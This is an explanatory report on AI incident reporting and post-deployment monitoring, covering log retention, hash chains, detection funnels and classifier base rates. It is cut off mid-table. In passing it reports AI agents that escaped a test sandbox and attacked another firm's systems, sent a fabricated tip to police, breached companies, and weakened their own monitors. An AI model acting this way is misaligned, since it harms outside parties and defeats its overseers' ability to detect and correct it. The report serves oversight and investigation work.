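# Incident reporting and monitoring for deployed AI systems when developers hold the data

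## What counts as an AI incident and who holds the evidence

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of harm from AI systems in use, so that developers, regulators and the public can work out what went wrong and prevent a repeat. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run such reporting systems for decades, but in AI they are new and patchy. Testing before release cannot cover everything people will later do with a system, so the record of its actual use is the best evidence of how it fails. Private companies hold most of that record. A developer is an organisation that builds a model and usually runs it for others. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, that uses an AI system in its own work or product. Outsiders who want to know how often these systems do harm depend on both to notice and report failures.

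### Incidents, hazards and near misses

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and the main disagreement is over whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires it. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Harm here means injury to people's health (including mental health), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is a hazard. Hazards include near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, and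 standing risks such as a design flaw.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers and editors build mainly from news articles, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out the database's current rules, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The harm does not have to be proven. An event is near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. Dangers that have not yet produced any such event go into a separate category, "issues". The guide also excludes, by default, errors that stay inside testing.

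The self-stopping robot can therefore count as a hazard under the OECD's definition but fit none of the database's categories, even though an engineer would want to know how often the safeguard activates. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, as safety researchers in other fields do. It is clearer to use "incident" only for events that led to harm and "near miss" for those that could have. Laws add narrower categories.

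Including hazards as well as incidents changes the record a good deal. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort world news into these two categories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, so counting only realised harm would exclude more than a third of the entries. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the monitor's entries for actual harm, merged duplicates with two other public databases, and ended with 9,001 incidents since 2016. This was reasonable for comparing harms with what companies tell investors, but it would be the wrong dataset for spotting a danger before it hurts anyone.

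Aviation and banking track near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking framework uses them in risk management. The argument against including them in AI incident reporting is that if every wrong chatbot answer counted as a near miss, the serious ones would be hard to find. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn editors against treating every software defect as an incident. Outsiders also often cannot tell whether an event caused harm or was a near miss. In an early annotated set of 100 records from the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

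Even people who share a definition of an incident can count differently, so a raw count means little without knowing what was treated as one incident. A single fault that gives thousands of users bad advice could be counted once or thousands of times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found 12 matching entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The OECD's monitor can instead count one event more than once. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry.

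### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose a furniture shop's website has an assistant that can answer questions and pay refunds, and a customer asks it for her money back. The shop's software adds standing instructions that she never sees, her order history, and perhaps a page of the returns policy and notes from earlier chats. It sends all of this, with her message, to the company that runs the model, through an interface that lets one firm's software call another's. There, automatic filters check the input, the model produces an output, and further filters check that output. The output may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the shop's software to do something, in this case pay the refund. The shop's software makes the payment and sends the result back to the model, which then selects the next step. A system that works through many such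 steps on its own is called an agent.

Every stage can leave a log, a stored record of what a system received, produced and did, with times, model version and account. No one party holds all of it. When the deployer and the company running the model are different firms, the view typically divides like this:

| Record | Company running the model | Deployer | User | Affected third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
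| The user's prompt | As the deployer forwards it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden instructions, retrieved documents, memory | Whatever the deployer sends | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Output | Yes | Yes | The part on screen | Only what reaches them |
| Tool calls | The request, plus any result sent back | The request, the action and the result | Rarely in full | Only the effect |
| Model version | Yes | The version it ordered | At most a product name | No |
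| Safety flags | Yes | Only what the company passes on | At most a refusal | No |
| Account data | The deployer's account | Its customers' accounts | Their own | No |
| Harm outside the system | Only if someone tells it | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

"Company running the model" may mean the developer or a cloud host. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples of both. OpenAI builds and runs the models behind ChatGPT and also supplies the application, so it holds the deployer's records as well. Mistral, a French developer, had its Mistral Large model hosted on Microsoft's servers, so the usage data goes to Microsoft. A developer in Mistral's position sees only the data its contract with the host provides for. Application developers and their users often expect privacy from hosts, which puts pressure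 on hosts not to examine usage data closely, although they may still process it anonymously to monitor safety.

The deployer's column looks the fullest, but it has gaps where the deployer has not kept logs. A software security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) calls for a record of who approved a security-critical action, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Only the deployer can record an approval given in its own office. When agents hand work to other agents, there are more steps to trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each hand-over include the calling agent's identity, its permissions and a number that links the step to the original task. Without these, an investigator may find out that a file was deleted and which agent deleted it, but not who requested the deletion. A failure can also result from a combination of the user's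 wording, a retrieved document, the model's behaviour and the tool, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes, in which case no single column of the table would explain it.

Third parties have the least access to evidence. A job applicant rejected by an AI screening tool may never learn that a model read her CV, and *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that most people do not know when they are subject to AI decisions. Organisations with security teams can know almost as little. In 2026, during an OpenAI test, an agent broke out of its restricted environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was not part of a product that customers were using, but the intrusion was real. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how evidence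 is split between organisations. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its test. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as responsible, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

Both sets of records existed there, but nothing linked them. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to create such a link. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the company running the model to search a short stretch of its logs for that phrase. A match leads to an account. The method works only if the company cooperates and has logs to search, and if the agent is still active.

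It also fails where no such company exists. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. A person with suitable hardware can then run the model without sending prompts or outputs to its developer, so the developer has no logs to search or hand over. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which receives the same data as any other host. But when deployers or individuals run the model on their own machines, any records are held by many small operators whom no regulator has on a list.

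### From event to regulator

A regulator learns of a failure from the company responsible only if four things happen. First, a system must record the event, and the record must survive until someone needs it, but companies delete logs after a set retention period. Second, someone must notice that something went wrong. Third, someone must recognise that the failure belongs to a category covered by a law or reporting scheme. A support worker may read a complaint, see a billing problem and close the ticket. Fourth, the company must send the report.

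Each step loses some of the events that survived the one before. With a vertical bar for "given that", the share that arrives is

P(arrives) = P(recorded) × P(noticed | recorded) × P(recognised | recorded and noticed) × P(reported | recorded, noticed and recognised).

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 events, systems record 800, staff notice 400 and recognise 200 as reportable, and the company reports 120. The rates at the four steps are 80%, 50%, 50% and 60%. None looks alarming on its own, but together they mean that only 12% of events are reported. A law that made the company report every event it recognised as reportable would raise the total only to 200, because the other 800 events were never recorded, noticed or recognised as reportable.

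Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel for public databases, with six filters, and argue that the biases at each one multiply. This can greatly change what a regulator sees. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 events are severe and pass each of four steps with probability 0.9, while the other 900 are mild and pass each with probability 0.3. The regulator then receives about 66 severe reports and 7 mild ones, so severe events make up nine tenths of the reports despite being only a tenth of all events. One therefore cannot multiply a noticing rate for one kind of event by a reporting rate for another.

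Nobody has measured all four rates for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, a wider class than harm to users, but the figure suggests that a company relying only on its monitors would miss many. The better numbers for the last two steps come from medicine. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey answered by 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, of whom 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous year. Only 30.8% of those 1,551 had formally reported any. The share of near misses that led to a report is probably lower still, since a nurse who saw five and reported one counts as a reporter. Harm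 seems more likely to be reported, since *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* notes that workload, fear and workplace culture suppress reports of near misses more than reports of harm.

Because the share of events that get reported is unknown, a count of reports cannot be used to work out how many events occurred. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA acknowledges the same limit in its voluntary aviation reporting system, whose reports cannot support an estimate of total frequency or a stable trend. A rise in AI incident reports may reflect more harm, more use of AI, or only that staff have become better at filling in the form.

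The chain also involves two delays. Detection delay runs from the event until the responsible organisation notices it. Reporting delay runs from then until the organisation tells a regulator, the people affected or the public. If an assistant starts to leak customers' addresses on 1 March, the company notices on 20 March and it notifies the regulator on 30 March, the detection delay is 19 days and the reporting delay is 10. A legal deadline that starts when the company becomes aware limits only the reporting delay. The detection delay can last for months without breaching such a deadline, and if it outlasts the retention period, the log is deleted before anyone looks for it.

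Reporting delay is easier to measure than detection delay, provided the company discloses when it noticed the harm. Measuring detection delay also requires the date the harm began, which public sources often lack. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish a start date for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. For the rest, they had to use the date under which a database had filed the case.

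## Which records are kept, for how long, and how they can be protected

If a company deletes a log before anyone notices the harm, it is hard to replace. Sending the same request again may not reproduce the original output, because an AI model may respond differently each time. Participants in a US government workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 raised this as an obstacle to forensic work, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting.

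### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, publish retention rules that differ by product and contract. The rules for consumer chats are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Deployers' software usually calls a model through an interface known as an API. The rules for that traffic are on OpenAI's data-controls page for developers and in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which deals with its strongest models. In late 2026 they came to this:

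| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat that the user deletes | Erased within 30 days | Erased within 30 days |
| De-identified copy of a consumer chat | May remain after deletion | Up to 5 years, if the user allows training |
| API prompts and outputs, by default | Up to 30 days | 30 days for its strongest models |
| Content flagged as breaking usage rules | Beyond 30 days if law or safety requires it | Text up to 2 years, risk scores up to 7 years |
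| Zero-retention contract | No prompts or outputs kept | Not for its strongest models, apart from a temporary option for some customers |

A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, so the longest-lasting record of an ordinary failure may be the user's saved chat. The developer keeps no comparable long-term record of API traffic unless the deployer has chosen a feature that stores conversations.

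The long periods in the table apply mainly to suspected misuse. If someone asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with a fraud and a filter flags the chat, Anthropic can keep the text for two years, as it can with flagged business chats. But if Claude gives a well-meaning user dangerous medical advice and no filter flags the chat, Anthropic keeps it only for the ordinary period unless the user sends feedback, which Anthropic keeps for five years. Anthropic can also keep a flagged chat's risk score for another five years after deleting the text. The score shows that a filter flagged the chat, but not whether the filter was right.

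Developers keep no record of some API traffic. Under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI stores no prompts or outputs except images that a filter flags as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps for review. An investigator who asks OpenAI for the rest as soon as the next day cannot get it. Even without such a contract, OpenAI keeps no monitoring log for audio transcription. If a transcription tool puts the wrong dose into a medical note, the deployer will hold any record of the error.

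Anthropic used to let eligible business customers use all its models with zero data retention. On 9 June 2026 it began requiring 30 days of retention for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Thirty days may well be enough to spot such an attack, but harm to users or third parties can take much longer to surface.

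### Harms that surface after the log has gone

Several cases from 2026 show how long that can be. All happened in developers' own training runs or tests, not in products customers were using, although the agents reached real outside systems. The dates come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga.

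On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody detected it for 72 days, until about 28 September. A log kept for 30 days would have expired on 17 August. A log kept for 90 days, which the article treats as typical for organisations' own audit records, would have lasted until 16 October, leaving the police 18 days to secure their copy if someone had told them at once. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, when a 90-day log would have had six days left. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, about a month after a 90-day log would have expired.

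These dates show that a 30-day log would have been useless in all three cases. They do not prove that anyone lost evidence, because developers may keep logs of their own tests for longer than customers' data.

A request made in time can stop the deletion. Both developers keep data longer when the law requires it, and Anthropic also does so during a safety investigation. But to make the request in time, somebody has to know within the month that harm has occurred and which developer's model was involved.

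### The European Union's six-month minimum

European Union law sets a longer minimum retention period, though not for most chatbots. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, scores credit or helps assess asylum claims, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and the deployer. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other laws, particularly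 data protection law, can change the period.

If an employer screens CVs with a product built on OpenAI's models, the firm that sells the product is the provider of the high-risk system and the employer is the deployer. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. OpenAI supplies only the model, so the six-month rule does not apply to the API logs it keeps for 30 days. A furniture shop's refund assistant is not high-risk, so these articles set no minimum retention period for its logs.

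The Act also gives little detail on what a log should contain. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It lists no fields for other high-risk systems, so providers have some room to decide whether to log full prompts and outputs. None of the three articles requires logs to be protected against later editing. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

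### How a hash chain exposes editing

The organisation that holds a log may also be the one at fault, so others need a way to tell whether it has altered the entries. The usual tool is a hash, a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. Anyone who repeats the procedure on the same data gets the same number, while even a small change to the data should give a different one. In a hash-chained log, each entry stores a hash computed from the previous entry's hash and the new record:

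hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record in entry i, hᵢ is the hash stored with it, and H is the procedure.

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's assistant for £40 back, but the assistant requests a payment of £400 and the shop's software pays it. A toy procedure can use only the amounts to keep the arithmetic short. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new amount, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

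| Entry | Record | Amount | Previous hash | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for a refund | 40 | 0 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Assistant requests a payment | 400 | 40 | 400 + 400 = 800 | 24 |
| 3 | Shop's software pays | 400 | 24 | 240 + 400 = 640 | 58 |

Someone at the shop now tries to hide the assistant's mistake by changing the amount in entry 2 to 40. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets 400 + 40 = 440, which leaves a remainder of 52, but the log stores 24. If the editor replaces the 24 with 52, the hash stored for entry 3 no longer matches, because 520 + 400 = 920 leaves 47 and the log stores 58. To hide the change, the editor would have to recompute the hash of entry 2 and of every entry after it.

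In the toy version, an editor could change 400 to 497 and get the same hash, because the two amounts differ by 97. Real systems hash the whole record, including the time, account and text, with a procedure such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to change a record and keep the same SHA-256 hash.

The hash chain alone gives little protection against someone who controls the entire log. That person can change entry 2 and recompute the later hashes, and the chain will still be valid. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries already form a valid chain. If that person deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 don't show that a payment followed.

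An outside copy of the latest hash deals with both problems. If the shop had sent the number 58 to an auditor that evening, a rewritten chain ending in 47 or a shortened one ending in 24 would not match it. With a real hash procedure, the auditor learns practically nothing about the customer from the number. Entries written since the last outside copy can still be changed without detection, so a company that sends one hash a day leaves up to a day of records unprotected.

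A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the system never logged or an entry that was false when written. If the assistant writes that a manager approved the refund when no manager did, the chain will preserve the false entry.

A company that chains its records can still delete the oldest ones when their retention period ends. It can keep the hash of the last deleted record as the starting point for checking the rest.

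Anthropic already keeps a protected log for a narrower purpose, recording each time one of its reviewers opens a business customer's retained conversation. The company calls the log tamper-proof, and reviewers cannot suppress or change its entries. The log records who read the data, which helps protect the customer's privacy, but it does not record what the model did.

### The log of the system an agent acted on

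To catch missing or false entries, an investigator needs a record that someone else made. When the shop's software pays £400, the shop's bank records the payment whatever the assistant's log contains. If the log shows £40 or no payment, the mismatch is evidence that the log is wrong or incomplete.

The same holds for any system that an agent acts on, such as a cloud service, a code repository or a government website. The receiving system writes its own log, normally with software that the agent does not run and in storage that the agent cannot reach, so an error or a deliberate edit in the agent's records does not affect that log. The Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past, and advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence. His firm has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the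 reasoning does not depend on his word.

The receiving system's log is less independent if the agent has administrator rights there, because the agent may be able to edit that log too. If the agent works through an employee's account, the log will attribute its actions to the employee, which is why the same article recommends giving every agent its own identity with short-lived credentials. The receiving log also shows only what arrived, not the instruction or retrieved document that prompted it. An investigator usually needs records from both systems, which are available together only until the shorter retention period ends.

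### The privacy case against long retention

Longer retention would help investigators, but companies would also hold more of what people type in confidence about their health, their legal troubles or their employers' secrets. Thieves can steal stored chats, and curious employees can read them. Others can demand them for purposes the users never had in mind, as happened in the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023.

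The New York Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that the model reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and three days later she refused to reconsider (Wang, *Order*, 2025). The order covered deleted consumer chats, temporary chats and ordinary API traffic. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI told the court that keeping chats that users wanted to delete was an "unprecedented" violation of privacy (Law360, *OpenAI*, 2025). Some users were angry to learn that deleted chats still existed, and VentureBeat quoted the software engineer Simon Willison warning that paying customers might well switch providers.

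OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October it still held some chats from April to September that year in restricted storage because the publishers continued to demand them.

The dispute over 20 million chats concerned older records. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the publishers accepted, but OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale was out of all proportion to the needs of the case.

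District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI held, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March.

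OpenAI handed over the 20 million chats, but the two sides still disagree about what it deleted. In a July motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had replaced over a million chats in the sample because it had kept deleting logs while the preservation order was in force. They also alleged that it had compressed tens of billions of others into an unsearchable form and misled the court about its ability to search at all. In August, OpenAI denied violating the order or misrepresenting its search tools (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions request appears to be undecided. As of 2 November, the copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

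For incident investigation, the timing of the preservation order matters more than the copyright question. The order came almost 17 months after the publishers sued, and it could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted. Few people harmed by a chatbot could obtain even an order like this. The search dispute also shows that a log can be kept and still be of no practical use.

The case also supports the privacy argument, since a court gave millions of strangers' conversations to litigants whose complaint had nothing to do with those people. Stein's safeguards only partly address this. The events described in a chat can identify its author even after software has removed the names, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. Removing more details can also make the data less useful. The first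 version of the sample that OpenAI produced had over 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per chat, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

Stein also reasoned that ChatGPT users had submitted their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the targets of a wiretap. This argument is fair for saved chats but much weaker for the deleted chats covered by the 2025 preservation order, because those users had relied on a promise to erase the chats within 30 days.

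A better way to address the privacy concern is to keep less of each event, but for longer. Times, model versions, safety flags and the names of the tools called usually reveal far less than the conversation. A developer could keep these for a year and delete the conversation text after a month unless someone complains. After the text was deleted, an investigator could still establish which model version was running and that the assistant had requested a refund at 10:01, but not what the customer had typed, so some cases would remain unresolved.

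OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a different approach for business customers, leaving the text with the customer and letting automated systems search it for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar scheme in which the records can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and alerts go directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries that found it hard to let a supplier hold their data.

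This meets most of the privacy objection, but it moves the evidence from the developer to its customers. A regulator who asks the developer about a pattern of failures across 50 companies may get a list of alerts, but would have to ask each company for the text. Whether the text still exists would depend on each customer's settings. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that participants in the May 2026 workshop saw the same conflict between preserving prompts and protecting the sensitive information in them. One of their proposals was for contracts to specify in advance which evidence each party must keep and hand over after an incident.

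## How developers find failures in their own systems

Even a complete and well-protected log is useful only if someone notices the failures recorded in it. Large developers handle far more conversations than their staff could read, so software has to select the few for people to review. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which fast checks screen live traffic and slower, more thorough checks follow.

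### From live filters to human review

The fast checks are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They screen prompts and outputs while the user waits, and can block a message or flag it for later. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through a cloud service, where its classifiers check for set categories of harmful content and give each match a severity level. Classifiers like these find only the kinds of problem their makers defined in advance. If a chatbot calmly tells a polite user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, nothing in the exchange may resemble the abuse or violence the classifiers are built to detect.

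Flagged exchanges go to slower classifiers, which can do more computation per message because nobody is waiting for a reply. A developer can also look for patterns across many messages. Microsoft's software tracks how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is, which distinguishes a customer with one borderline prompt from one with hundreds.

Developers also periodically check stored logs. These checks can find kinds of failure that the live classifiers miss, but only while the company still has the logs. In May 2025 Anthropic described safeguards for models that might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These combined real-time classifiers, later monitoring of stored traffic, and a bounty programme for outsiders who report flaws.

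Developers learn of other failures only when a user complains. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly offered a channel for reporting problems and eight had bounty programmes, which mostly concern security flaws. A company may do more than it publishes, so these counts are minimums.

At the end of the process, people decide whether each alert or complaint is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. At Microsoft, employees confirm or correct the software's classification on secured computers, and a manager has to approve their access. The industry has no standard scale for these decisions, so one company's "high severity" may be another's "medium". Sidhu and colleagues warn that as AI systems and their monitors grow, it may become harder to catch incidents without overloading staff with alerts.

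### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

Sorting alerts takes so much work mainly because serious failures are rare. Suppose a developer screens 100 million chats, and one in 100,000 contains a particular serious failure. The developer's classifier flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless chats (its false-positive rate).

| | Real cases | Harmless chats |
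|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,899,001 |

The 900 true alerts sit among about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts are real. In general, if p is the share of chats with a real case, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Reviewers in the example have to open about 112 chats for each real case they find. At two minutes per chat, reviewing the full set would take one person 84 forty-hour weeks.

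A more sensitive classifier would barely help, because 99% of the alerts would still be false even if it caught all 1,000 cases. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless chats, a very demanding standard for software that judges free text.

This is why developers put a slower second classifier between the live filter and the reviewers. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive 810 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly half of the alerts they read are real. However, the number of missed cases rises from 100 to 190. The gain also depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. If the same innocent phrases trigger both, far more than 1% of the false alarms will get through.

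### What a clean sample can rule out

A developer can also have people read a random sample of chats, whether or not a filter flagged them. This is a direct way to estimate how many cases the filters miss, because a missed case raises no alert. But if one chat in 100,000 contains the failure, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no cases.

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that a clean sample still allows. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random chats contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

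(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers find no failures in a random sample of n chats, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no failures in 10,000 chats is therefore consistent with a rate of 0.03%, or 300,000 failures per billion chats. A developer could truthfully announce that its reviewers had found nothing while the problem affected hundreds of thousands of conversations. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 at the same confidence level, reviewers would need to read 300,000 chats and find no failures.

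The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. Recognising cases is difficult. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that checking a single chat thoroughly could take extensive research when it involved complex code or specialist questions. They gave most of the work to AI models, which makes larger samples practical but brings back the base-rate problem. A model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 300 of 300,000 harmless chats, so people would still have to check its findings.

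### Grouping conversations instead of reading them

Classifiers need a definition of the problem in advance, and random samples are slow to read. Anthropic built a tool that avoids both difficulties by sorting large numbers of conversations into groups that nobody has to define beforehand. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
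2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the conversations that lie close together.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

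An analyst then browses the groups, from broad headings such as writing help down to narrow ones, without opening any conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Staff also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024.

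Clio also let Anthropic check its classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and staff looked for groups of conversations where its ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, so this figure is not a true sensitivity, though staff could use it to decide what to investigate.

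Clio works poorly for rare failures. If one chat in 100,000 contains a dangerous answer, a run on 250,000 chats will include about two or three, which are too few to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic has since extended the approach with a related tool for overseeing Claude when it operates a computer, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). Clio also supplied the data for an index of how people use AI at work, which began with about a million conversations from a single week, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). *Where can AI be used?* (2026) records similar studies by Microsoft, on about 200,000 conversations, and OpenAI, on about a million. All three studies used language models to sort conversations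 by work task, so they measured what people do with AI and not how often it fails.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research teams use it to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each team studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. The Stanford University team looked at where people's work with Claude breaks down.

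The pilot also showed that the tool can easily exaggerate failures. If the question is "What did the assistant do wrong?", the model will name a fault in every conversation, even when nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the instructions for writing group summaries favour clear descriptions of harm, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations.

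How well the method protects privacy is still in dispute. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from invented chats in a local copy of Clio. However, auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any user from the pilot's data. Unlike Clio, the Urania system offers a formal privacy guarantee.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures from a developer's own monitoring concern mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of serious distress. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) multiplied the suicide-related share by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and the last column of the table below does the same for each sign.

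| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
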